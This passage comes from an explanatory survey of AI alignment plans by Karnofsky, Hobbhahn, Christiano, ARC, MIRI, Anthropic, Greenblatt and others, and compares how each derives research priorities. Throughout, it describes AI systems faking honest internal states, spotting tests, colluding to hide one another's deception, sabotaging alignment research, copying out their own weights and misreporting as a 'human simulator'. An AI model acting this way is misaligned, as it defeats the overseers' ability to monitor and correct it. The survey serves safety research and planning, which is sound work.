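The derivation also shows how using a method can undermine it. If researchers learned to read from a model's internal state whether it was being honest, Magma could reward honest-looking states during training, but the model might then learn to fake them. Karnofsky suggests that the method may be more valuable as a test that Magma never uses for training, because a model that has never been penalized for its internal state has had no pressure to disguise it. He sees a similar difficulty with searching for bad behaviour. A capable system might work out that the tempting situations it met in training were all tests and that the current one is real.

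One experiment Karnofsky proposes is meant to remove a system's reason to hide that it would attempt a takeover. Magma puts the system in a virtual environment that it could take over, and commits to spending $10 million running that environment and then shutting it down, whatever the system does. Since Magma will not punish a takeover there, a system inclined to attempt one has less to lose by revealing that inclination. He notes that the system might still behave well in the hope that some later AI would reward it.

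The plan relies heavily on AI systems checking one another, and he identifies two main obstacles. First, people have to settle the systems' disagreements, and they may find misleading arguments as convincing as true ones. Second, the systems might collude, with one concealing another's deception in exchange for a later reward. He would vary the systems' abilities, information and incentives to make collusion harder, but he says it is an open question how much collusion would undermine the scheme.

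Karnofsky concludes that the risk is serious but not inevitable. He thinks people disagree so much partly because some assume that disaster would take many separate failures, while others assume that success would require many things to go right. He accepts neither assumption, because a single discovery could decide the outcome either way. Most importantly, he would expect almost everything on the list to fail if AI systems quickly became far more capable than the people and systems supervising them. The plan therefore depends on the same kind of continuity in AI progress as DeepMind's.

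The plan also depends on having the 6 to 24 months. One of the audits he suggests would spend a hundred times the usual effort examining a piece of code that had already passed Magma's checks. A company with only a few weeks could do little of this, however sound the reasoning behind the plan.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research plans for an imagined AGI company with less time, which fully believes it will build AGI by 2027. The company promises to carry out his plan but will not accept a delay of more than three months. He considers Karnofsky's list insufficient for such high stakes, though he says Karnofsky probably did not intend it as a complete plan.

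In his median timeline, AI can replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory by 2027, and by 2028 AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He bases this on the speed of recent progress, the companies' own statements, and the lack of any fundamental obstacle that he can see in the current way of building AI. He concedes that companies have some incentive to exaggerate, but points out that several people who have left them still expect short timelines. He argues that even readers with longer timelines should treat his as plausible, with a probability of perhaps more than 10%, which is enough to make a plan necessary.

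He makes deliberately conservative assumptions about safety. He assumes that researchers make no major breakthrough in scalable oversight or in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, so developers have only improved versions of the tools that existed at the start of 2025. He also assumes that governments pass no major new laws and sign no major treaties, that the paradigm stays the same, and that nobody is willing to stop racing.

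From these premises he derives two goals that developers must reach at a minimum:

- They must keep the model's weights secure. Anyone who has the weights, a trained network's adjustable numbers, can run the model. If a thief copied them, or the model copied itself out of the company's control, nobody could guarantee that the people running it would use any of the safety measures that researchers had developed.
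- The first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully. Scheming means pursuing hidden goals while appearing aligned. Hobbhahn hopes that this system will do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and that developers will use the results to align the next system. If it sabotages the work, they will build every later system on bad research.

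The plan aims to reach a point at which AI systems can research how to align AI far beyond human level and people can trust the results. It leaves that research to AI systems because, on Hobbhahn's assumptions, people will not have time to do it themselves.

He sorts the work into two layers and calls the first essential. The first layer contains six items: keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable and true to what drives their actions, monitoring that reasoning and their actions, limiting the damage a scheming system could do, understanding how scheming develops, testing whether these measures work, and security. The second layer contains better training methods, fundamental research, openness about companies' safety plans, and a stronger safety culture.

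Hobbhahn likes interpretability and scalable oversight, but he puts them in the second layer because, with two or three years left, he considers it too risky to work out the fundamentals first. He would still fund some of that research and have people try immature methods on realistic tasks, for instance by building the best detector of bad behaviour that current interpretability allows. He also wonders whether human researchers should write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, instead of doing many experiments themselves. That makes sense only if AI systems capable of carrying out the proposals arrive before the proposals go out of date.

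Hobbhahn acknowledges weaknesses in his plan, which he calls a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach. He never says how much risk the company would accept or how much it would spend on safety. He also notices an inconsistency. He wants companies to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary use, and up to five times in high-stakes use, to keep AI reasoning readable, but a company that refuses to wait more than three months might refuse that too. The inconsistency matters more than the missing numbers. The plan doesn't work as written in any scenario, because it needs the company to be hurried in one place and patient in another.

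### Two objections to the 2027 plan

A reader named Akash replied that the plan leaves governments out. He called this assumption plausible but said it excludes work that would make the US government more likely to get involved, or to act well if it did. A plan built around governments would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, people trained to explain misalignment to senior officials, and preparations for what the other companies should do if one pulled far ahead. He added that governments can change course suddenly, as the United States did after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

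Hobbhahn had explicitly stated that he expected no major changes in governance. His default scenario also gave the US government an important role in protecting the leading project from theft and attack. But he treated government policy as fixed, while Akash treated it as something the plan could change. A scenario describes forces outside the planner's control, so planners have to decide which forces those are. Someone at an AI company may be right to assume that no law will come, but if everyone who could influence the law assumes this, a law becomes less likely.

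Another reply questioned the word "indispensable". According to Hobbhahn's text, catastrophe would be very likely if developers kept the first research-accelerating system's reasoning readable and monitored it well, but had no second line of defence. The commenter thought such a system would very probably not be scheming successfully, and could not see how anyone so pessimistic about this case could still expect the full plan to work. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said it would be more accurate to say that leaving out an item raises the risk clearly above what he or humanity should accept.

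Which research to fund depends on whether the plan needs all six items or only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each item has an 80% chance of working. If all six are indispensable, the plan has a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance of working. If any one would be enough, and they fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.2⁶, or more than 99.99%. The real situation is somewhere between these two cases. In the first case, a funder should put the next grant into whichever item is most likely to fail. In the second, another grant would make little difference. The choice therefore also depends heavily on whether the measures fail independently. Hobbhahn admits that he has no strong evidence that they do, and would like to see experiments comparing how different safeguards fail.

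### Working backwards from a safety case

Cotra, Karnofsky and Hobbhahn all reason forwards, from premises to dangers to research. The research they list addresses the dangers they thought of, but the method doesn't show that it would be enough. A planner can also reason backwards by taking a conclusion that people would like to be able to defend, writing out the argument for it, and building the research agenda from the steps that nobody can yet prove.

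A safety case is well suited to this because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The company trains the system by debate, in which AIs criticize each other's answers before a judge, as in DeepMind's plan. The argument has four steps, and the table adds what could break each one and what research would help.

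| Step in the argument | What could break it | Research that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the system good at debating | The system deliberately held back, or training never tried the strategies that win | Ways to tell whether training has brought out everything the system can do |
| A system that debates well is mostly honest | Judges find some false arguments more convincing than true ones | Theory and experiments on when the honest side wins |
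| The system does not become much less honest once it is in use | Real work brings situations that training did not | Continued training during use, and studies of how honesty carries over to new tasks |
| The use can tolerate some errors | One mistake is enough to cause great harm | Working out which research tasks are forgiving and how small errors add up |

Debate also appears in Karnofsky's plan, but as one promising idea among many. In the safety case, each piece of research has a specific purpose. The case also shows that success on one step is not enough, since proof that honest debaters win would be of little use if the system stopped being honest after deployment. Separate groups can work on separate steps without first agreeing on the whole case.

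The fourth step limits what the argument can establish. The argument might support using AI to run many small experiments that people can repeat, but it could not support letting an AI make a decision that would be disastrous to get wrong even once.

Working backwards has its own weaknesses. Authors can leave a step out, and then nobody does the research for it. For example, the second step depends on the unstated assumption that the debaters oppose each other, and Karnofsky's worry about collusion is a reason to doubt that they always would. A list of unproved steps also doesn't show whether anyone could prove them before the system arrives, so a planner who works backwards still needs assumptions about timelines.

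### Working backwards from a good future

*What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, 2022) starts from a future in which the arrival of transformative AI has gone well. It tells six short stories about how that might happen and lists "catalysts" that would make each one more likely. In one story, alignment is much easier than expected. In another, many technical and legal safeguards work together, so that each catches what the previous one missed. The other four stories are that an accident leads to strict regulation, that the first transformative system happens to be aligned by luck, that the United States and China agree to restrict dangerous development, and that a government project gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety.

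In the accident story, for example, an AI system at a finance firm exploits a loophole and causes a stock market crash that eliminates hundreds of millions of jobs. After a public outcry, governments restrict advanced AI, which slows its development and gives alignment researchers more time, money and recruits. The catalysts derived from this story include lobbying, publicity, independent auditing firms, tests of AI systems and "red teams", groups that look for ways a system could fail. Red teams are the only catalyst that appears on the lists for three of the six stories.

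One reader doubted a link in the accident story, arguing that regulation after such a crash would probably cover the use of AI in finance and would not stop companies from developing ever larger models. If so, the accident would not give alignment researchers the time the story needs. Working backwards made the doubtful link easy to find, because the story spelled out how one event was supposed to lead to the next.

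The stories produce much less alignment research than the safety case does. Most of the catalysts concern governments, companies and public opinion. In the accident story, researchers use the extra time to develop much better alignment solutions, but the story does not describe the solutions or how researchers find them. A story can skip a technical problem like this, which leaves research on that problem off the list. A safety case has to address the problem because it must show why a particular system is safe.

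Readers also asked whether the stories end too early. One pointed out that the story of easy alignment doesn't address whose goals the aligned systems would serve, or what a well-meaning developer should do with them. The authors replied that they had left out such problems to save space. Another reader asked how long any of these successes would last. The authors replied that the most realistic good outcome would never feel fully stable, and that no realistic scenario looked more stable than the present situation with nuclear weapons.

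## Should the assumed future be the likely one, a hopeful one or the worst one?

Cotra, Karnofsky and Hobbhahn each chose a scenario to start from, but their reasons differed. The choice of scenario determines much of the research list before any derivation begins, so it needs its own justification.

Alignment researchers have mostly argued for assuming a likely future, the worst plausible future, or a hopeful one in which the planner's own work could make the difference. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, has argued for the first two at different times.

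### Assuming that AI comes from known methods

In 2016 Christiano asked researchers to suppose that developers build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. This "prosaic AGI" would come from methods that already existed, mainly reinforcement learning, with much more computing power. He put its chance above 10%, without claiming it was the most probable future, and argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research anyway. His approach therefore only loosely counts as planning for the likely future.

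He worried that developers would know how to train such a system to earn a reward they could measure, but not to do what people want. He imagined an organisation run by software trained to maximise profit. Its shareholders benefit while they control the machines and the reward signal, and the law restrains it while it is weak, but a more capable version could escape both the shareholders' control and the law. Developers might agree to handicap their systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors could overtake a cautious majority.

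The assumption gives researchers something definite to work on now. Christiano also argued that not knowing the details of future systems slows research less than people think. If the most likely version of an unknown detail has probability p, learning the detail in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, because researchers can always assume that version. If p is 25%, the speedup is at most a factor of four. This limit is less reassuring when several details are unknown. If four independent details each have a most likely version with a 50% chance, the chance of guessing all four is about 6%, and the limit rises to a factor of 16.

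Christiano added that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is otherwise, and that AI is more likely to be built with known methods if it arrives early. Even an AI that needed one new idea would probably reuse many existing techniques. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), some of whose researchers thought prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align, started an agenda based on a similar assumption in the same year. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* starts from the premise that future AGI may plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. Christiano replied to the pessimists that "nobody can solve this" is very hard to establish, since it covers every approach that anyone might try. If it were true, though, people would need to know, because they would have to rely on developers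 agreeing to hold back.

Developers could use the results of this kind of research. Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and, according to TIME, was a principal architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that Magma uses in Karnofsky's scenario. Neural networks trained in this general way were still the standard in 2026, so the assumption has held for a decade.

The policy has two risks. First, a method that fits current systems also makes them more useful, and so more profitable to build. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the interviewer asks Christiano whether he regrets inventing one such method. Second, a method can pass every test on current systems yet fail once a system understands its evaluators better than they understand it, as Alex does in Cotra's story.

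### Assuming the worst that is still plausible

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he still assumed that developers would use machine learning, but he no longer relied on any guess about what the networks would learn.

He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on neural networks learning in certain ways. He wanted one that would work however they learn, and he rejected any technique for which he could tell a plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. The technique also had to be competitive, since developers are unlikely to adopt one that leaves them far behind their rivals.

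Christiano thinks this high standard could make the research easier in some respects. Thinking of one way a method could fail is quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can work with toy examples, because the method has to succeed there too, and they don't need to predict what future AI will look like. He guessed a 25–50% chance of finding a method that seems to work. A failed search might still show why alignment is impossible, or which facts about the world would have to hold for it to be possible, and he counts that as a victory too.

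Which methods he rules out depends largely on which stories he accepts as plausible. He examined imitative generalization, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data well. He imagined an AI that made predictions by simulating atoms, so its model contained nothing recognisable as a person or a table. Then he noticed that the story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. He replaced the atoms with a simpler but equally alien model, and the method failed again. He rejects a story only when it contradicts something people know about the world, so a very improbable story can still rule out a method.

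Many people told Christiano that he had set himself an impossible task. One reader objected that strong optimisation normally produces systems that deceive their makers, so there was no reason to expect that researchers could always avoid it. Christiano compared such deception to a computer that opens a malicious file and starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger. This may be what happens if the programmers take no precautions, but it still seems like a mistake that good code could prevent. His estimate depends heavily on that intuition, and he says it would be crazy to be confident based on it.

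### One round of the game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the policy into a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a consistent way it could fail. Its example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, and chooses the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences could produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that it will be misleading, and the problem is getting the AI to report this.

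The first round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes adding a "reporter", which reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in cases they cannot follow.
2. The breaker describes a test case. Suppose the AI reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities, and people reason with a different one. People have a variable for where the diamond is, while the AI has only variables for what is at each point in space.
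3. The builder explains what the reporter should learn in this case. It should find the point where the AI places the diamond and translate that into human terms, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. It ignores what the AI has worked out about the diamond, calculates what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator.
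5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, but in this round that fails. People understand every training case, so both reporters give the same answers and training has no clear reason to prefer the honest one. If the people labelling the cases make a mistake, training prefers the human simulator, which copies the mistake.

The human simulator would report that the diamond was safe whenever the video looked good, so the breaker wins. The builder then tries again, each time with a new idea that fixes the previous failure.

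| Builder's idea | What it fixes | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person secretly tampers with the vault and labels the result, while others only watch | The labels now include tricks that people watching would miss | The reporter imitates an ideal human observer, who checks every trick a person could invent but misses tricks that depend on physics no person knows |
| AI assistants first help people to learn more science | People can use and label some of those tricks too | Training might discover knowledge much more cheaply than science does, so people could not catch up at a reasonable cost |
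| Search directly for the model of the world that helps people predict best | People get the benefit of the cheaper way of finding knowledge | The best model may contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond, so they cannot label anything |

The breaker wins only with a clear case, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and in some sense knows that the answer is wrong.

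Christiano and colleagues admit that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, but argue that powerful AI will probably use something similar for some of its reasoning. They add that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy system but fail on a simple one. This makes the toy case a reasonable first test. A developer cannot use the game to estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator, and it was not designed for that purpose.

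### What the worst-case programme has produced

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. At one stage of the competition, ARC had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also published counterexamples to several further ideas. The research group behind EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* later took up the problem as a project of its own.

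The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own work has since become more mathematical. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC wants to calculate the estimate from the network's internal structure, because testing the model on sample inputs can miss rare failures. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. The estimate must also stay accurate during this training, which could otherwise lower it without making the model safer.

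According to the matching sampling principle, a central idea in this work, for any network design and any desired precision, some such calculation does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights, and it reports that its methods often do much better than sampling. This result is concrete, but it concerns average behaviour over random networks. A developer would need to estimate rare behaviour in one trained model, which is much harder. Five years after the first round of the game, the programme has produced a clearly stated problem, a way of testing ideas, and some mathematics that may help, but not yet a method that developers can use to make a model honest.

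### Different reasons for assuming the worst

People who assume the worst may have quite different reasons, and they should answer the charge of being far-fetched differently. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates several:

- An opponent is searching for the weak point. If ten people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find one that they miss. It does not matter that most possible actions are harmless, because the AI is not choosing at random.
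- Most of the possibilities are bad. Training might usually produce misaligned models, for example, although the training process is not trying to. Here the frequency matters. If half the models that training could find are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is about half.
- A solution to the hard problem also solves easier ones. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, which is usually false, because a code that survives this will survive anything milder.
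- The bad futures are where extra work helps most.
- Many unlikely failures add up, so it is worth removing them one by one. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling the training data. He doubts that this will happen, but thinks there may be a hundred dangers about as plausible.

He also mentions a general reason, which he credits to Greenblatt, that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

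Shlegeris noticed that he had been confusing the first two reasons. Blocking some of a misaligned AI's routes through training achieves little, because the AI will use another. But making misaligned models rarer helps, since a model that training never produces cannot fight back. Christiano's game relies mainly on the third reason, so the breaker can use a test case that nobody expects to occur.

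The fourth reason is that extra alignment progress helps most when good and bad outcomes are about equally likely. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is how far alignment progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. A little extra progress raises P at the rate P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in the first case. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on futures that are worse than expected. By the same reasoning, someone who expects disaster should work on futures that are better than expected, which leads to the third policy.

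### Planning for a world that people can still save

The argument for assuming a hopeful future is that nothing anyone does will matter if alignment is impossibly hard, so planners may as well assume that it isn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, attacked this reasoning in a serious post published under a joking title on April Fools' Day 2022. He thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to align AI, and proposes that people judge their work by how much it improves the log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance of survival is a definite achievement, which he calls dying with more dignity.

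He objects that a person who reasons from a convenient falsehood is no longer planning for the real world. In practice, he says, people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet a discouraging fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true and so may as well suppose it false, and after a few rounds they are planning for a world with almost no chance of being real. If the argument worked at all, he says, it would allow only one improbable assumption, ever. Schemes defended this way also tend to be harmful, because their defenders can dismiss any criticism with the same excuse, and they take resources from more realistic work.

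If people survive, Yudkowsky expects it to be because something turns out unexpectedly better than their model predicted, and because people who had been facing the facts were ready to use it. Nobody can say in advance what the surprise will be, so relying entirely on one specific miracle is a poor way to prepare. He adds that an alignment idea that seems 40% likely to work has no real chance. He bases this judgement on his experience and offers no record of past ideas to support such a large discount.

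*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument and accepts his goal, but finds his attitude demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who can win only if that card comes up should play as though it will, which is the kind of conditioning Yudkowsky criticises. This works in cards because the player knows what is in the deck and is waiting for one particular card, whereas an alignment researcher does not know which favourable surprises are possible and can easily end up counting on several. Writing down each hopeful assumption with its probability would meet part of Yudkowsky's objection by keeping track of how many there are, but it would not help a researcher who had picked the wrong out.

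### Plans that assume away the hard part

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a related complaint about particular research programmes in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). His main concern there is what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which he expects an AI's abilities to extend rapidly to many new areas while its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but once people became clever enough they invented birth control.

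Soares thinks most plans do not deal with the problem of keeping a highly capable system aimed at a goal that people chose. He says that training an AI to be truthful requires solving this problem, and he thinks nobody can solve it even for a goal as simple as making diamonds. He thinks researchers who divide AI into narrow services, none of which has broad goals, are trying to avoid the problem. He supports interpretability research but expects it to solve the problem only if its tools still work on a far more capable system, that system happens to be easy to aim, and the tools show researchers how to aim it.

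Soares applies the same criticism to ARC, whose programme, he says, seems to assume that training produces most of an AI's abilities. If an AI instead gains abilities by accumulating knowledge after training, as people do through culture, the usual methods of correcting it may not work on those abilities. The reporter might also stop understanding the AI's concepts when it matters most. So a worst-case method can contain a hopeful assumption about something the breaker never thought to vary. Soares warns that he may be misrepresenting the people he criticises, and he praises them for trying.

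Christiano replied that ARC already looks at abilities that arise in other ways, such as long chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after deployment, and asks whether its methods would still work. He considered some of these cases real problems but saw none that would end the programme. He found the idea of a sharp left turn too vague to use, since Soares had not described an AI whose thinking would defeat the reporter. One reader answered that describing the danger precisely may be the hard part, so researchers who work only on precisely stated problems could miss it. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer not to fix a known way of intercepting messages because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

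Christiano's reply is more useful than Soares's argument for deciding what to do next, because a researcher can test a method against a described failure. But it doesn't show that Soares is wrong about the danger. A planner can use both by asking, for each proposed method, where the AI's abilities are expected to come from, and then considering what would happen if they came from somewhere else.

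### Karnofsky's playbook

Under all three policies, planners choose a future to aim at. Karnofsky proposed in 2023 that they might not need to. He distinguished a plan, which people need when they will certainly fail unless several unusual things go right, from a playbook, a set of actions that each help somewhat whether or not the others succeed. (Stein-Perlman uses "playbook" differently, for a rule that matches plans to observations.) Karnofsky thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover, though nowhere near a good enough one, even if the field of AI safety does not grow and makes no surprising discoveries.

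His playbook has four kinds of action, and he asks what both a small and a large success would achieve in each:

- **Alignment research.** Modest progress in checking AI systems' work could be enough if the first human-level systems turn out to be fairly easy to align. A cheap method that also worked for much more capable systems could solve most of the problem.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Even a voluntary rule with loopholes would make it more awkward and expensive to release a dangerous system. Governments could later copy the rule and enforce it.
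- **A careful AI company.** It could fund safety research and show other companies good practice. With a lead of several months, it could have its AI systems do a huge amount of alignment research.
- **Information security.** Making a powerful AI system slow and difficult to steal would protect whatever lead a careful company had. He sees little chance that security alone could make up for failure elsewhere.

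Success in one area can help another. For example, a single convincing demonstration that an AI had learned to hide its misbehaviour would strengthen the case for standards. Karnofsky calls support for an AI company the trickiest item and the one that could do the most harm. He discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Christiano is optimistic for a similar reason. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he mentions several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. If one thing goes badly, something else could still go well. The playbook also avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection, because its user does not have to pretend that any convenient assumption is true.

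But the playbook still assumes that partial successes count. Karnofsky believes this partly because he doubts that AI will quickly become far more capable than the people supervising it. He thinks it could happen but has seen no reason to put the chance above 50%. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, somewhat better oversight and somewhat stricter standards might not change the outcome, and people would need a plan in Karnofsky's sense after all. The playbook is therefore well suited to spreading effort when nobody knows which scenario is coming, but much less useful to someone who already believes that only one narrow path leads to success.

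### Matching the policy to the decision

A plan can assume the likely case on one question and a better or worse case on another. Google DeepMind assumes the likely case for how developers will build AI and a worse one for timelines. Its assumption that AI will improve without sudden jumps is closer to the hopeful case.

Assuming the likely future suits decisions about systems that developers are about to build. A company that has to install safeguards next spring needs ones that fit the models it will have then. But this assumption misleads people who treat success on those models as evidence about much more capable ones.

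Worst-case assumptions are right for judging a safeguard that has to hold against a capable opponent, especially if one failure would be irreversible, but they are a bad way to rank imperfect safeguards. A cheap monitor that catches 90% of dangerous actions and one that catches 10% both fail Christiano's test, but a developer with nothing better should install the first.

Assuming a hopeful future can help someone who expects disaster decide where a grant or a few years of work could still change the outcome. They should record how unlikely that future is and use its real probability in every other decision. For example, a researcher may work on a method that needs five years in the hope of having that long, but should not tell a government that five years are available.

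## How do research priorities change from one scenario to another?

Planners who do not want to rely on one future can describe several and work out which research to prioritize in each. Anthropic did this by varying how hard alignment might be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research varied how much time people would secure for safety, and two researchers at MIRI varied who would control AI development. The AI Futures Project instead described one recommended future in great detail.

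### If alignment is easy, hard or impossible

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) places the difficulty of building safe advanced AI on a scale from very easy to impossible and divides the scale into three cases.

In the optimistic case, existing techniques such as human feedback and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. Constitutional AI trains a model to criticise and correct its own answers using a written list of principles. The main dangers in this case are misuse, mass automation and shifts in power between countries. Alignment research would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers.

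In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible but enough focused work can prevent it. If alignment is towards the easier end of this range, researchers can make progress by refining techniques like Constitutional AI. If it is towards the harder end, Anthropic's most promising approach is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand.

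In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so developers must not build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a disaster and raise the alarm. In a slightly less hopeless version, the world would halt AI progress while researchers kept working on the problem.

Anthropic thinks one research programme can serve all three scenarios. It wants better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of measuring how safe an AI is. Techniques that work would serve as safeguards, and if every technique fails, Anthropic would show the failures to governments as evidence. It calls this a portfolio approach and aims it mainly at the intermediate scenario, where research is most likely to change the outcome. The harder the problem turns out to be, the more Anthropic would rely on finding flaws in its training methods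 rather than inventing new methods.

But the three cases are hard to tell apart. A model that passes very demanding tests could be safe, or it could be good at deceiving its testers, so the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to tell safe models from deceptive ones with other approaches, and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. This was its main reason for betting heavily on interpretability, which by 2023 had succeeded only with small language models and parts of image-recognition models.

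Anthropic also wrote that people should act as though they may be in a pessimistic case until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. It did not explain how much evidence is enough, so the rule is compatible with almost any decision, including Anthropic's own decision to train some of the most capable models so that its researchers can study them. Its reasons for training them were that some dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems and some safety methods work only on large models. It also admitted that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

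There is some evidence that Anthropic still plans around the three cases. The 2023 essay was still on its website in July 2026, and the bumpers plan that Anthropic published in 2025 was meant for the intermediate case. But that plan was one person's opinion, and the essay doesn't give probabilities for the three cases or divide the budget between them. The cases are still part of how people at Anthropic think, but it is unclear how far they determine what the company spends.

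### If people buy ten years, or no time at all

Greenblatt's Plans A to E differ in who is willing to make sacrifices for safety. Several end in a handoff, when a company lets AI systems take over developing their successors, including the safety research and strategic decisions.

| Plan | Who is willing to pay | Time for safety work | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, under a strong international agreement | About ten years | Very large investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
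| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort while the government protects the lead |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Intensive work on misalignment, then a quick handoff that may be "janky" |
| D | A small team inside the company | Whatever the company's schedule leaves | Getting safety research out of AI systems with little computing power, and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |
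| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Increasing political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E, according to a published abstract of his post. Other summaries put his figure for Plan D at about 45%. These are tentative personal estimates, so the ranking of the plans by risk is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D rather than Plan A, the more obvious target. He considers how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous it would be, and a small improvement in a likely situation can be worth more than a large one in an unlikely situation. Since Plans C and D take place inside AI companies, he emphasises what the companies' staff and leaders do.

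The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* shows what Plan C would involve. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the underlying draft, divide the work into four phases:

1. The company prepares until AI systems roughly triple the pace of AI research and development.
2. AI systems are now capable enough for scheming to be a serious worry, and useful enough to speed up safety research. The company concentrates on containing them and getting good work out of them.
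3. Once the systems have enough general ability to do the remaining safety research themselves, the company pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy.
4. The company hands off. It keeps some of its lead, because the AI systems will also need time to build their successors safely.

Greenblatt and Larsen's draft also describes conditions that would change these priorities. If security were so poor that Chinese developers advanced mainly by using leaked American models and methods, the company would lose almost none of its lead by slowing down, because the followers would slow down too. It could then match the pace that China would manage by itself. If alignment looked too hard for a handoff, the company might try whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human mind on a computer so that people could work as fast as AI. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence,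 that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous funding, which makes it almost hopeless in Plan C. The company could also let its rivals overtake it, put everything into safety research and give them the results, but Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would agree to this.

They warn that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimates. He puts the risk at 45% in the less favourable Plan D, and it should be lower in Plan C. The draft is rough and has two authors, so the difference may not mean much, but it suggests that a few percentage points are not a good reason to choose between neighbouring plans.

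### If governments halt AI, race, stand back or threaten sabotage

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, the two MIRI researchers, described four trajectories in May 2025. They are mainly interested in how countries respond to advanced AI, so most of the questions they raise are about governance:

- **A halt.** Countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, which Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, and later use them. Researchers would need to find out what features an Off Switch must have, how much computing power future systems will take to train, and how governments could use controls on specialised chips to keep a halt in force for a long time. They would also need to know how to convince different countries that the risks are real.
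- **A US national project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. This raises the questions of whether the project could keep its own systems under control and its technology out of the hands of thieves, and what it would do about rivals.
- **A light touch.** Governments intervene about as little as they do today. The question is then which safety measures companies would accept, and what governments would need to know to notice a crisis.
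- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The threat works only if each country can see enough of its rivals' projects to act in time, so researchers would need to know whether it can.

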